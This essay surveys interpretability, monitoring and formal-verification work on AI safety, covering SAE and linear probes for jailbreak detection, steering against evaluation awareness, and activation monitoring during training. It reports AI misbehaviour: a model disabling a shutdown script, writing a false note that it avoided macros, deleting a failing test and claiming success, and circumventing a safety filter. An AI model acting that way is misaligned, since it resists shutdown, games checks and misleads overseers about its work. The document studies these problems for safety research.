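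To get better evidence, the team looked for a task that people already wanted done and that could be scored objectively. It chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised by a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). A classifier would read the activations in one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and predict whether the user wanted something harmful.

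The training set had 4,046 prompts and used four jailbreaks. The most important test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The researchers also made some harmless prompts look dangerous by quoting a harmful request and asking the model only to count its words or put it in capitals.

The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which used every number in the activations, with an SAE probe, which used only one or a few features. They expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts and the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. If harmful intent is made up of a few simple concepts, a classifier that can use only those concepts is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

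The team scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature did worse. SAE probes with five or more features scored nearly as well as the linear probe but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy than it did on unfamiliar prompts.

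The researchers wondered whether they had trained the SAEs on the wrong kind of text, so they trained them further on chat conversations, which helped, but not enough. They also trained a linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On familiar prompts, this probe scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the SAEs further trained on chat. The SAEs had apparently lost information that mattered most when the jailbreak was new.

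SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones very well, because the harmless set contained questions while the harmful set contained only instructions. A classifier could therefore have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team fixed this and similar flaws before the main comparison. The fixes also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, although another group had shown that simpler methods could find such flaws.

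This result was only one of the team's reasons for abandoning SAEs. Other researchers had recently reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models, remove dangerous knowledge or build other classifiers, although Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. SAEs also missed some concepts and split or merged others in confusing ways. Nanda told Marks that if SAEs were so good, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring behaviour that nobody could explain, and suggested looking for versions that needed fewer resources, even if less accurate.

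### Whether the test was fair

Marks objected that even a perfect SAE, one that split a model's activations into concepts people could understand with nothing missing, could have lost the comparison. A classifier that used only a few of those concepts might still cope no better with new jailbreaks than one that used all the activations. In his view, the team had tested the general idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought there had never been a strong reason to expect that.

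Marks argued that a fairer test would use the understanding an SAE provides, by having a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier could rely on. He had used this approach to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's occupations from their biographies. But he acknowledged that other researchers had since done well on the same task just by deleting gendered words, so his success was weaker evidence for SAEs than it had seemed.

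Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs that a linear probe could do it and they couldn't. The team also admitted that it was no longer sure an ideal SAE should have beaten the probe. If even a good SAE would have lost, the result is only weak evidence that the team's SAEs were bad.

Marks's objection is a weak defence of interpretability, because he thought that when a simple method beats SAEs, researchers should usually conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they had believed. He also didn't count a linear probe as interpretability if researchers used it only as a classifier, since they could do that without understanding anything about the model.

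He thinks interpretability is mostly valuable where nobody can collect the right training examples. For example, one model might tell people what is true and another might tell them what they already believe. The two models give the same answers whenever people know the right answer, so people can't label examples that would teach a probe to tell them apart. A commenter doubted that this would happen often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The harmful-intent test couldn't settle the disagreement, because the team had thousands of labelled prompts.

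### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Nanda's team set out a broader change of direction, which it called pragmatic interpretability. The team had once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now thought that this goal was still far off but that partial understanding had already proved useful. It wanted to choose projects by how much they would help make advanced AI safe.

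A project now begins with an important problem, such as how to tell whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers then choose a proxy task, a smaller task that they can carry out and score on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress on the larger problem. Better reconstruction scores for SAEs had not convinced them of this.

Researchers can also explore something simply because it interests them, but they have to set a deadline in advance. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. At the deadline, the researchers discuss their findings, ideally with somebody outside the project, and try to show that they can do something measurable with them. A correct prediction about how the model will respond to a change can be enough. If they have nothing to show, the team recommends extending the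 work once at most.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They started by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or obey. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The researchers stopped there, without studying its internals. (Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.)

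These rules limit how much work goes into an inconclusive attempt. Researchers who might have spent six months on a project now have to justify continuing it after two weeks. The drawback is that some good projects look hopeless at that stage. How much this matters depends on which projects the team stops, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a team starts 100 projects that take 30 days each. Of these, 70 would never work, 27 would give an ordinary result worth 1, and 3 would give a breakthrough worth 30. A review on day 10 stops 63 of the projects that would never work, but also 10 that would have succeeded. The remaining 27 projects continue for another 20 days, so the team spends $100 \times 10 + 27 \times 20 = 1{,}540$ days instead of 3,000.

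| Policy | Ordinary results | Breakthroughs | Value per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 27 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Review stops both kinds of success equally often | 18 | 2 | 5.1 |
| Review stops every breakthrough | 20 | 0 | 1.3 |

The review is worthwhile if breakthroughs look as promising after ten days as ordinary successes do. If they look like failures at that point, the team saves half its time but loses most of the value of its work.

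### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Some critics think that the most important discoveries look like failures early on. One asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world, and to consider only plans that would produce results within ten years. On this view, short deadlines and measurable tasks may steer a generation of researchers away from science that could solve the problem.

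Nanda's team agreed that undirected research might produce more breakthroughs, though its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But they thought interpretability already had plenty, because many researchers enjoy that kind of work. They also pointed out that researchers who have new ideas or see signs of progress can decide to continue past a deadline. Others defended the team's approach, arguing that most progress comes from small improvements and that safety researchers can reduce the risk a great deal without a complete theory of intelligence.

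A second objection is based on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The team's own example was a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly reasons "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a test and still miss every careful liar. The team answered that researchers should keep looking for differences between the proxy task and the real problem, and replace the task when it stops being useful. That takes judgement, which the proxy task was partly meant to reduce the need for.

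Another critic argued that pragmatic interpretability judges two kinds of progress by one standard. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but researchers who do it have to compete with black-box methods that skip that work. Projects survive if they improve a score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The critic's example was the natural language autoencoder. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced one of its descriptions, and the tool can describe thoughts the model never had. It may therefore fail to explain the model and also be a poor safety monitor.

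The team had anticipated part of this objection and replied that a proxy task, such as the auditing game, can test understanding directly. But searching the training data also worked well in that game, so a team that always prefers the simplest method that works would often have little reason to look inside the model.

The evidence on SAEs points more towards sensible selection than towards crowding out, where the cheap method removes the reason to use the deep one. Nanda's team had a large computing budget and more than a year, and it stopped after the tools performed badly. The team also said that Google gave it a lot of freedom and hadn't pushed it to prove its usefulness. Employees may not be neutral on that point, but the published results support their decision to stop.

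### Steering against evaluation awareness

The team's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have been behaving well only because it knew it was being tested. In that case, the result would be almost no evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

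Researchers led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, and steered against it while rerunning the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The method needed contrasting prompts, some arithmetic on the resulting activations and a rerun of existing tests. Directions from SAEs worked no better.

The 8% has two possible explanations. Steering may have revealed how Sonnet 4.5 would behave when it didn't suspect a test, or the direction may have included concepts related to misbehaviour and made the model behave worse. Nanda's team thought the second explanation unlikely, and Anthropic can partly check for it by also steering with random directions. Even so, the experiment estimated the effect of evaluation awareness without explaining how it works.

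### Unstated awareness in Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic was measuring how often a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Its summary for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural audit. The detailed figures show that this percentage depends heavily on what counts as a transcript.

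The researchers first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They then used an activation verbaliser, an early relative of the natural language autoencoder, to describe the model's activations just before each of its replies. Another model checked these descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness.

| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| One turn by the model | 7.6% showed awareness, stated or not; 9.4% were ambiguous |
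| One conversation, as the model experienced it | 28.7% showed some unstated awareness |
| One full investigation, with all its conversations | More than half showed some |
| One turn in ordinary coding work at Anthropic | About 0.3% (7 of roughly 2,700) |

The 29% refers to conversations, and a longer conversation has more turns in which awareness can appear. If each turn had a 7.6% chance and the turns were independent, a four-turn conversation would show awareness 27% of the time. The rate is even higher for full investigations, partly because some end with a debriefing in which the investigator discusses the test.

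The low rate in ordinary work suggests that the tool wasn't finding evaluation awareness everywhere. But ordinary coding tasks are much less dramatic than the audit's scenarios, and Anthropic warned that the model might suspect a test more often in real high-stakes situations.

In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, as if the request were real. Nothing in the transcript gave a reader reason to doubt the refusal, but the verbaliser described the model's activations as belonging to a safety evaluation.

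Anthropic also steered an early version of the model against three directions representing being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when watched. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model helped more often with misuse. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested was common but had only a limited effect on behaviour.

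### Monitoring activations during training

Anthropic also used its SAE to flag worrying transcripts from Mythos Preview's training, which it had never done on such a scale. In one transcript, the model had to delete some files but a bug had left it without a tool for doing so, so it emptied them instead. As it reasoned about this workaround, a feature that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The workaround was reasonable, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it recognised. The finding gave the company a reason to examine the training task, which would have looked fine from the result alone.

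Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that this monitoring revealed, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for the features themselves. Doing so might have taught the model to hide the activity while keeping the behaviour, which would have made the monitor useless.

The tools also revealed reasoning about graders. Anthropic told the model to complete one task without macros, small programs that automate steps. The model used them anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The verbaliser described this line as a marker meant to mislead a checker, though the model had written nothing about being graded. In another case, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens.

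### What these tools couldn't show

The SAE found no sign of a grader in the second case. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser because the idea appeared so often, and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. A simple probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. When two tools disagree, a lab can't tell which is right without cases where it already knows the answer.

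Active features can correctly show that a model is avoiding a check without showing whether it thinks that is wrong. In one coding session, a safety filter blocked the model from using a dangerous setting. The model acknowledged the block and then looked for a way round it. Features for secrecy and breaking rules were active, which could suggest deliberate wrongdoing, but the verbaliser's output indicated that the model considered its workaround legitimate.

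Anthropic also tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common later in training. This was closer to a deep study, and it was largely inconclusive. The effect of a feature on behaviour often changed during training, so the researchers couldn't explain the trend by showing that one feature had become stronger. In some cases they instead found a likely cause through a plain text search of the training data for key phrases from the misbehaviour.

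Anthropic published that failure, though labs seldom disclose cases in which they attempt a deep explanation of a frontier model, fail to get one and find an easier alternative. The text search worked because the training data contained examples close to the misbehaviour. It would be less helpful for a fault with no obvious source.

### Later models and the size of the effect

White-box checks have since become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards. The Mythos 5 card reported significant rates of evaluation awareness, some of it unstated, and introduced more detailed measurements. It also reported that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. By November, the share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or higher for evaluation awareness had reached 43% for Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, the figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and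 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% isn't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview. The newer score reaches 6 only if the AI investigator can connect the awareness to a specific choice by the model, whereas the older figure included awareness that might have had no effect. Even the newer score doesn't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

A quick black-box experiment described in peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, came closer to measuring the effect. It used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

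The experiment took a couple of days and covered one obvious trap, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model about a test may also affect it differently from letting it guess. But the experiment measured a change in behaviour, which the more elaborate white-box scores had not. The two methods would work well together, because researchers could use white-box tools to find scenarios in which a model suspects a test, then change the evidence in those scenarios to see what the model does.

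### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has put a simpler white-box tool, the probe, into a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini. Several of the researchers had also worked on the SAE experiment, which used a linear probe as the simple baseline for SAEs.

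A lab could have a second language model read every request, but that might double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues' best probes were about as accurate as a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The first probes failed on long prompts. A basic linear probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

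$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when its average token score is above zero. A harmful passage has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt, the average falls to about −0.98, and the probe misses the same passage. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text, so that harmless text around an attack can't hide it.

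They got the best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones on:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

When the probe passed 8% of prompts on to the other method, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error ranges were wide. The combination allows the probe's result to be treated as inconclusive in some cases, which can then be resolved with fairly little compute.

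However, these probes didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept changing their prompts until one worked. Their task is also easier than detecting a deceptive model, because researchers can write thousands of requests for help with a cyberattack and label them correctly.

### Whether labs adopted the cheap parts

With the interpretability tools that labs use regularly, researchers do most of the difficult work once, then repeat a smaller part of it for each new model.

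| Tool | What carries over | What researchers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Steering against evaluation awareness | Contrasting prompts and audit scenarios | Finding the directions, choosing a strength and running the audit |
| Misuse probe | Labelled prompts and probe design | Training a small classifier |
| SAE on one layer | List of concepts and software for sorting transcripts | Training the SAE and finding the relevant features |
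| Activation verbaliser | Training method | Training a language model to describe the new activations |
| Explaining changes during training | Some of the tools | Most of the analysis |

The first two rows fit the pattern best. A steered audit was quick enough for the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. SAEs and verbalisers take more work, but Anthropic reduced it by training its SAE on one layer of a single snapshot and building the verbaliser from an earlier version of the same model. It hasn't published the computing time or staff hours for either.

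The methods closest to a full explanation are less prominent. In February 2026 Anthropic tried attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the model's output, as a practical tool on Opus 4.6. Two months later, its list of recurring methods for Mythos Preview didn't include them, although the researchers used a simpler way to estimate which features affected the output. The September card for Mythos 5.1 has about four pages of white-box analyses, compared with about 32 for Mythos Preview. They appear in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, so their main purpose there was to help readers judge the behavioural tests. The section might be shorter because the work had become routine, or because Anthropic did less of it.

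These tools are useful as well as cheap. Linear probes were more accurate than SAEs and cost less, and steering changed a result that Anthropic would otherwise have misread. A lab that cared only about performance might have chosen the same tools. The best evidence that cost doesn't decide everything is that Anthropic kept using SAEs after Google DeepMind had concluded that they weren't worth so much of the field's effort. Anthropic wanted to find unexpected problems in training transcripts, and Google's researchers also thought SAEs were useful for that.

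### The argument over interpretability's promise

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for investing more in interpretability in an April 2025 essay. He wanted researchers to be able to give a model something like a brain scan, which would reveal flaws such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He thought extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that researchers needed to understand models better before then. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

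Nanda was more doubtful about reliability, arguing in May 2025 that interpretability was unlikely to provide dependable proof that a model wasn't deceptive, because researchers can't be sure their tools have found everything important. He still wanted labs to use it as one safeguard among several, since behavioural tests have serious weaknesses too.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been sceptical of interpretability for longer. He left it out of a list of unsolved safety problems he published in 2021. In 2025 he argued that a large model may be too complex to explain through its smallest parts, much as nobody predicts the weather by following individual molecules. He preferred to study broad patterns in a model's activations and use them to monitor or control it.

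Steering directions and probes fit Hendrycks's approach well, so labs' adoption of these white-box tools doesn't refute him. It also matches Nanda's view that partial methods can add protection. Amodei's hope depends on methods that reliably find hidden faults, and in experiments with planted faults, current tools still miss many of them. He could reply that this is a reason to invest more. Anthropic's tools have improved quickly since his essay, and AI systems now do some of the work that used to limit them.

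Marks takes a different position from all three. He doubts that a complete and precise account of a model would be much more valuable than a rough one, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should be useful already. By that standard, the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging. The November survey by Barez and colleagues lists pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six directions for the field. The risks it lists include false confidence from partial understanding and the other safety work that researchers give up to pursue interpretability.

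## Formal proof and theoretical work

Marks's view that a useful method should already be useful in a rough form doesn't fit formal proof. A rough picture of a model's activations can give a lab something to investigate, but a proof with a gap guarantees little, because the fault may lie in the gap. Large proofs also used to take years, but in 2026 AI made them much less work to write. This offers a rare chance to test whether people avoid deep methods because each attempt takes so much work.

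### What a proof needs

A proof about software needs a stated property, a mathematical model of how each instruction changes the machine's memory, and a derivation of the property from that model. A proof checker tests the derivation step by step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI system can write the derivation even if it often makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

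Many such proofs rely on a condition $I$ that guarantees safety whenever it holds. The engineer shows that it holds at the start and that no operation can break it:

$$I(s_0), \qquad I(s) \Rightarrow I(\mathrm{op}_k(s)) \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, 100$$

Suppose a sandbox offers 100 operations, and the team has checked that 99 of them preserve the condition when the lab has to decide on a release. If the last operation can break the condition, the other 99 results no longer guarantee safety, because each assumes that the condition held beforehand. The team has ruled out some ways of escaping, but it hasn't shown that the model can't escape. When a proof stalls, it's also hard to tell whether the next step is difficult or the claim is false.

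Unfinished proofs can still be useful for finding bugs. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* describes the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all other software on a machine can do). The team found 16 bugs in the kernel's C code through testing and student projects, then another 144 while verifying the code. A lab that abandons a proof may therefore keep some bug fixes, although it won't know how many bugs remain.

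### What engineers can specify

The software around a model is the easiest part to write theorems about. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 translate the company's toolkit for building agents into formal mathematics. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events). In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) call this good news but don't think it shows that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right property to prove and the right model of the system.

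Formal verification risks producing a valid proof of the wrong statement. The Ethereum Foundation's notes on a verification project that uses the proof language Lean list what people still have to trust after a proof succeeds, including the underlying logic, the program that implements it, and the specification. A bug in the software that translates an engineer's statement into Lean's core language can't make a false theorem pass, but it could lead the checker to approve a correct proof of something the engineer never meant. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification, but hearing that someone has verified a system doesn't give him much confidence that it works.

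Honesty is much harder to specify than a sandbox. A first attempt might require that, for every input $x$, whatever the model $M$ claims is among the things it believes:

$$\forall x: \ \mathrm{claims}(M(x)) \subseteq \mathrm{beliefs}(M, x)$$

A computer can produce the text $M(x)$, but nobody has a formal definition of a claim that covers fiction, irony and misleading omissions, or knows how to compute a model's beliefs from its activations. Even a perfect definition would miss some kinds of deception, because people can mislead by saying only true things.

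Supporters of an approach called guaranteed safe AI want to prove that AI systems meet a formal safety specification. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares this with how structural engineers model the forces on a bridge to estimate its tolerances, but notes that a safety specification goes far beyond such models. An engineer can state in tonnes the load a bridge has to carry, but harm to the people who use a chatbot has no comparable unit.

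### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The seL4 team finished its first full proof in 2009. Verification took about 20 person-years, and Trustworthy Systems puts the total at about 25, including design, documentation and coding. Much of that went into new research and tools, and the team thought it could repeat the whole job in less than ten. Even the original cost compared well with that of conventional high-level certification, which would have been about $8.7 million for the kernel under an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line, and would have given less assurance.

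In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes.

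Each fuzz test already implied a property, namely that the program shouldn't crash. The researchers turned these expectations into formal statements, and Claude wrote the proofs. For a test program $p$, a typical statement has the form

$$\forall x \ \text{with}\ |x| < 64\ \text{MB}: \quad \mathrm{run}(p, x)\ \text{ends in a normal exit}$$

The number of inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs, while the proof covers them all.

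| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 7,500 lines of C in one kernel | 239 entry points in 123 libraries |
| Property | The code does what its specification requires | No crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, written by hand | About 180 million lines, written by Claude |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | A few weeks |
| Not covered | Assembly code and start-up code | Threads, dynamic linking and faults in real hardware |

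Proving that a program won't crash is much weaker than what was proved for seL4, since a program can give wrong answers without crashing. The proofs also assume a simplified machine. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers treated each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, running on Linux and a RISC-V processor. A library could still have bugs in code that the chosen entry points never reach.

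*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard, which is closer to what the seL4 team did. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library. Where Claude had to change the code first, the proof applies to the repaired version, so users get the guarantee only once they install it.

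EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the targets Claude couldn't prove, along with the proofs that needed no code changes. Other teams can now start from the same specifications.

### Whether adoption followed the fall in cost

People predicted the effect of cheaper proofs long before it happened. In *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, microkerneldude (2016), a member of the seL4 project, estimated that verified software cost two to three times as much as ordinary software. He thought closing that gap would leave no excuse for skipping verification. The main cost was labour, because people wrote almost all the proof by hand. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) writes that formal verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

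Other groups have started their own proofs. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a type of processor that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. The security firms Zellic and V12 built the proof using frontier models and expert guidance. They worked on the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't undermine the result. The project was already under way when Anthropic published, which suggests that several teams noticed the lower cost of proofs around the same time.

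Keles thinks AI has now made formal verification mainstream. He points to a growing number of startups and to interest from the people who lead OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor. Interest is easy to express, so the finished proofs are better evidence than the examples he gives.

As the cost of proofs fell, AI also became very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which made proofs more valuable to anyone who might be attacked. Anthropic gives this as the reason for its project, and Kleppmann adds that people need some way to trust all the code AI now writes. Part of the rise in adoption may therefore come from higher demand, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of lower cost.

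Even so, the episode is evidence against one kind of crowding out, in which passing an easy check removes the reason to want a proof. Fuzzing, the easy check here, was as available in October as it had been for years, but people still took up proof once it became practical. Without fuzzing in 2015, the maintainers of a small library probably still wouldn't have spent years on a proof. The old fuzz tests also made the new work easier by supplying the properties to prove.

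Whether the same would happen with checks on AI models is less clear. Cheaper proofs helped in software because engineers could already specify what they wanted a program to do, but they can't yet specify what it means for a model to be honest. These proofs protect ordinary programs, so their closest use in a decision to release a model would be to verify a sandbox.

### The Alignment Research Center's bet

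The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, is trying to explain neural networks precisely enough to predict what they do without running them. Paul Christiano makes the case for this work in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), where he announces his return as ARC's executive director. ARC wants to find explanations of a model's behaviour automatically, use them to predict how the model will act in situations that weren't in its training, and then train it to behave well in those situations too.

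Christiano describes two bets. The first is that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one in the end. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds complicated behaviour by making many small adjustments to a network, and ARC hopes a similar search could find explanations. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

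The alternative to explaining a network is to run it many times and count. Suppose it is right 95% of the time. Measuring that with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes

$$n = \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{0.001^2} = 47{,}500$$

runs, and ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many. ARC conjectures that estimates based on an explanation can improve faster than this as researchers spend more computing power. The larger advantage would be in situations a lab can't stage, such as one in which the model correctly believes that nobody is watching.

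For a chess program, such an explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games would take. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the predicted chance of winning would drop there, but the output would be a number, not a readable statement that the bad play was deliberate. For a more dangerous model, Christiano would ask how likely it is that an investigation of some incident would find something terrible.

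That question avoids the need to define honesty in a formula by leaving the judgement to the imagined investigators. It fails if the model could deceive them as well, and Christiano says the approach would still be far from bulletproof. One commenter objected more broadly that a complete account of the computation can't settle which differences in behaviour matter, because whether a model serves someone's intentions depends on what that person wanted and on facts about the world. Christiano's question narrows this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as terrible.

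### The smallest networks

ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. Christiano says that explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small networks, would be a huge milestone. One of these models has 432 parameters and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers. Gemma 2 9B has about 20 million times as many parameters.

A commenter on the post reported having already explained that network. By this account, it makes mistakes only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close to separate, and its accuracy calculated from the weights is 95.3019%, which matches the figure from sampling. The commenter also described a smaller network that is wrong on only 1/12,915 of its possible inputs. The code is private, so other researchers can't easily check these results.

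ARC also wants methods that work on larger models simply by using more computing power, and Christiano says it is prepared to give up on any method that scales less well than training does. A person who spends weeks working out a small network's 432 parameters by hand may learn a great deal about that network without getting closer to a method that scales this well.

### Odds that would put off most labs

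Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks ARC's next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Existing methods may be good enough without ARC's work, but he sees a 20–30% chance that they break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and ARC is meant as a backup for that case.

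He also expects that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. That is much longer than the two weeks Nanda's team allows a new direction, but it could keep a failed attempt from lasting for years.

Christiano believes that the safety community undervalues this kind of research, but he estimates that ARC will probably fall short of its main goals and says he understands why other researchers choose more pragmatic work. A lab could reasonably turn the work down, especially when much of the benefit would go to others. Public funders may be better placed to take such risks. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* from ARIA, a British government research agency, combines long-term bets on the theory and tools behind formal methods with funding for teams that apply existing methods to real problems.

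### Cheaper research and the problem of checking it

AI labour could speed up much of this work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had been working on one since 2024. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents that wrote it generated about six billion tokens. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible.

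Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that cheaper research may not produce trustworthy conclusions. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that the AI systems doing the research aren't deliberately sabotaging it. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts can disagree about whether an answer is right. Inferring a model's real-world behaviour from an honesty test is a fuzzy task, and human judgement about it may be systematically wrong.

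If people train an AI system to satisfy human reviewers on such tasks, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may be unlike any mistake a person would make. For example, an AI doing research might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Today's models already misreport their work on difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite results showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT‑5.5 lied about finishing a task in 29% of samples.

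Scientists usually correct errors through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues think relying on this is too dangerous for alignment, because a lab might discover that its assessment was wrong only after deploying a misaligned model.

They also worry that research papers, like safety checks, can share a blind spot. Suppose a lab puts the chance that its next model is scheming at 10%, and AI researchers write ten papers that all find nothing wrong. Each result is half as likely if the model is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose that they all rely on one assumption about how models work, and that there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false and the papers tell the lab nothing. The likelihood ratio for all ten together is then

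$$0.8 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} + 0.2 \approx 0.2$$

and the remaining chance of scheming is 2.2%, about 200 times as high. Another 90 papers based on the same assumption would still leave it at 2.2%. Cheap research adds papers easily, but the lab needs a test of the assumption.

The best reply is Kleppmann's point that a proof checker can confirm each step is valid without anyone reading the proof. At the density of the seL4 proof, Claude's 180 million lines would fill about three million printed pages. Bowkis and colleagues accept that proving a theorem is a crisp task, so their argument mostly doesn't apply to this work, but it does apply to choosing which theorem to prove. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic could use software to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library, but no library contains an agreed statement of what it means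 for a model to be safe.

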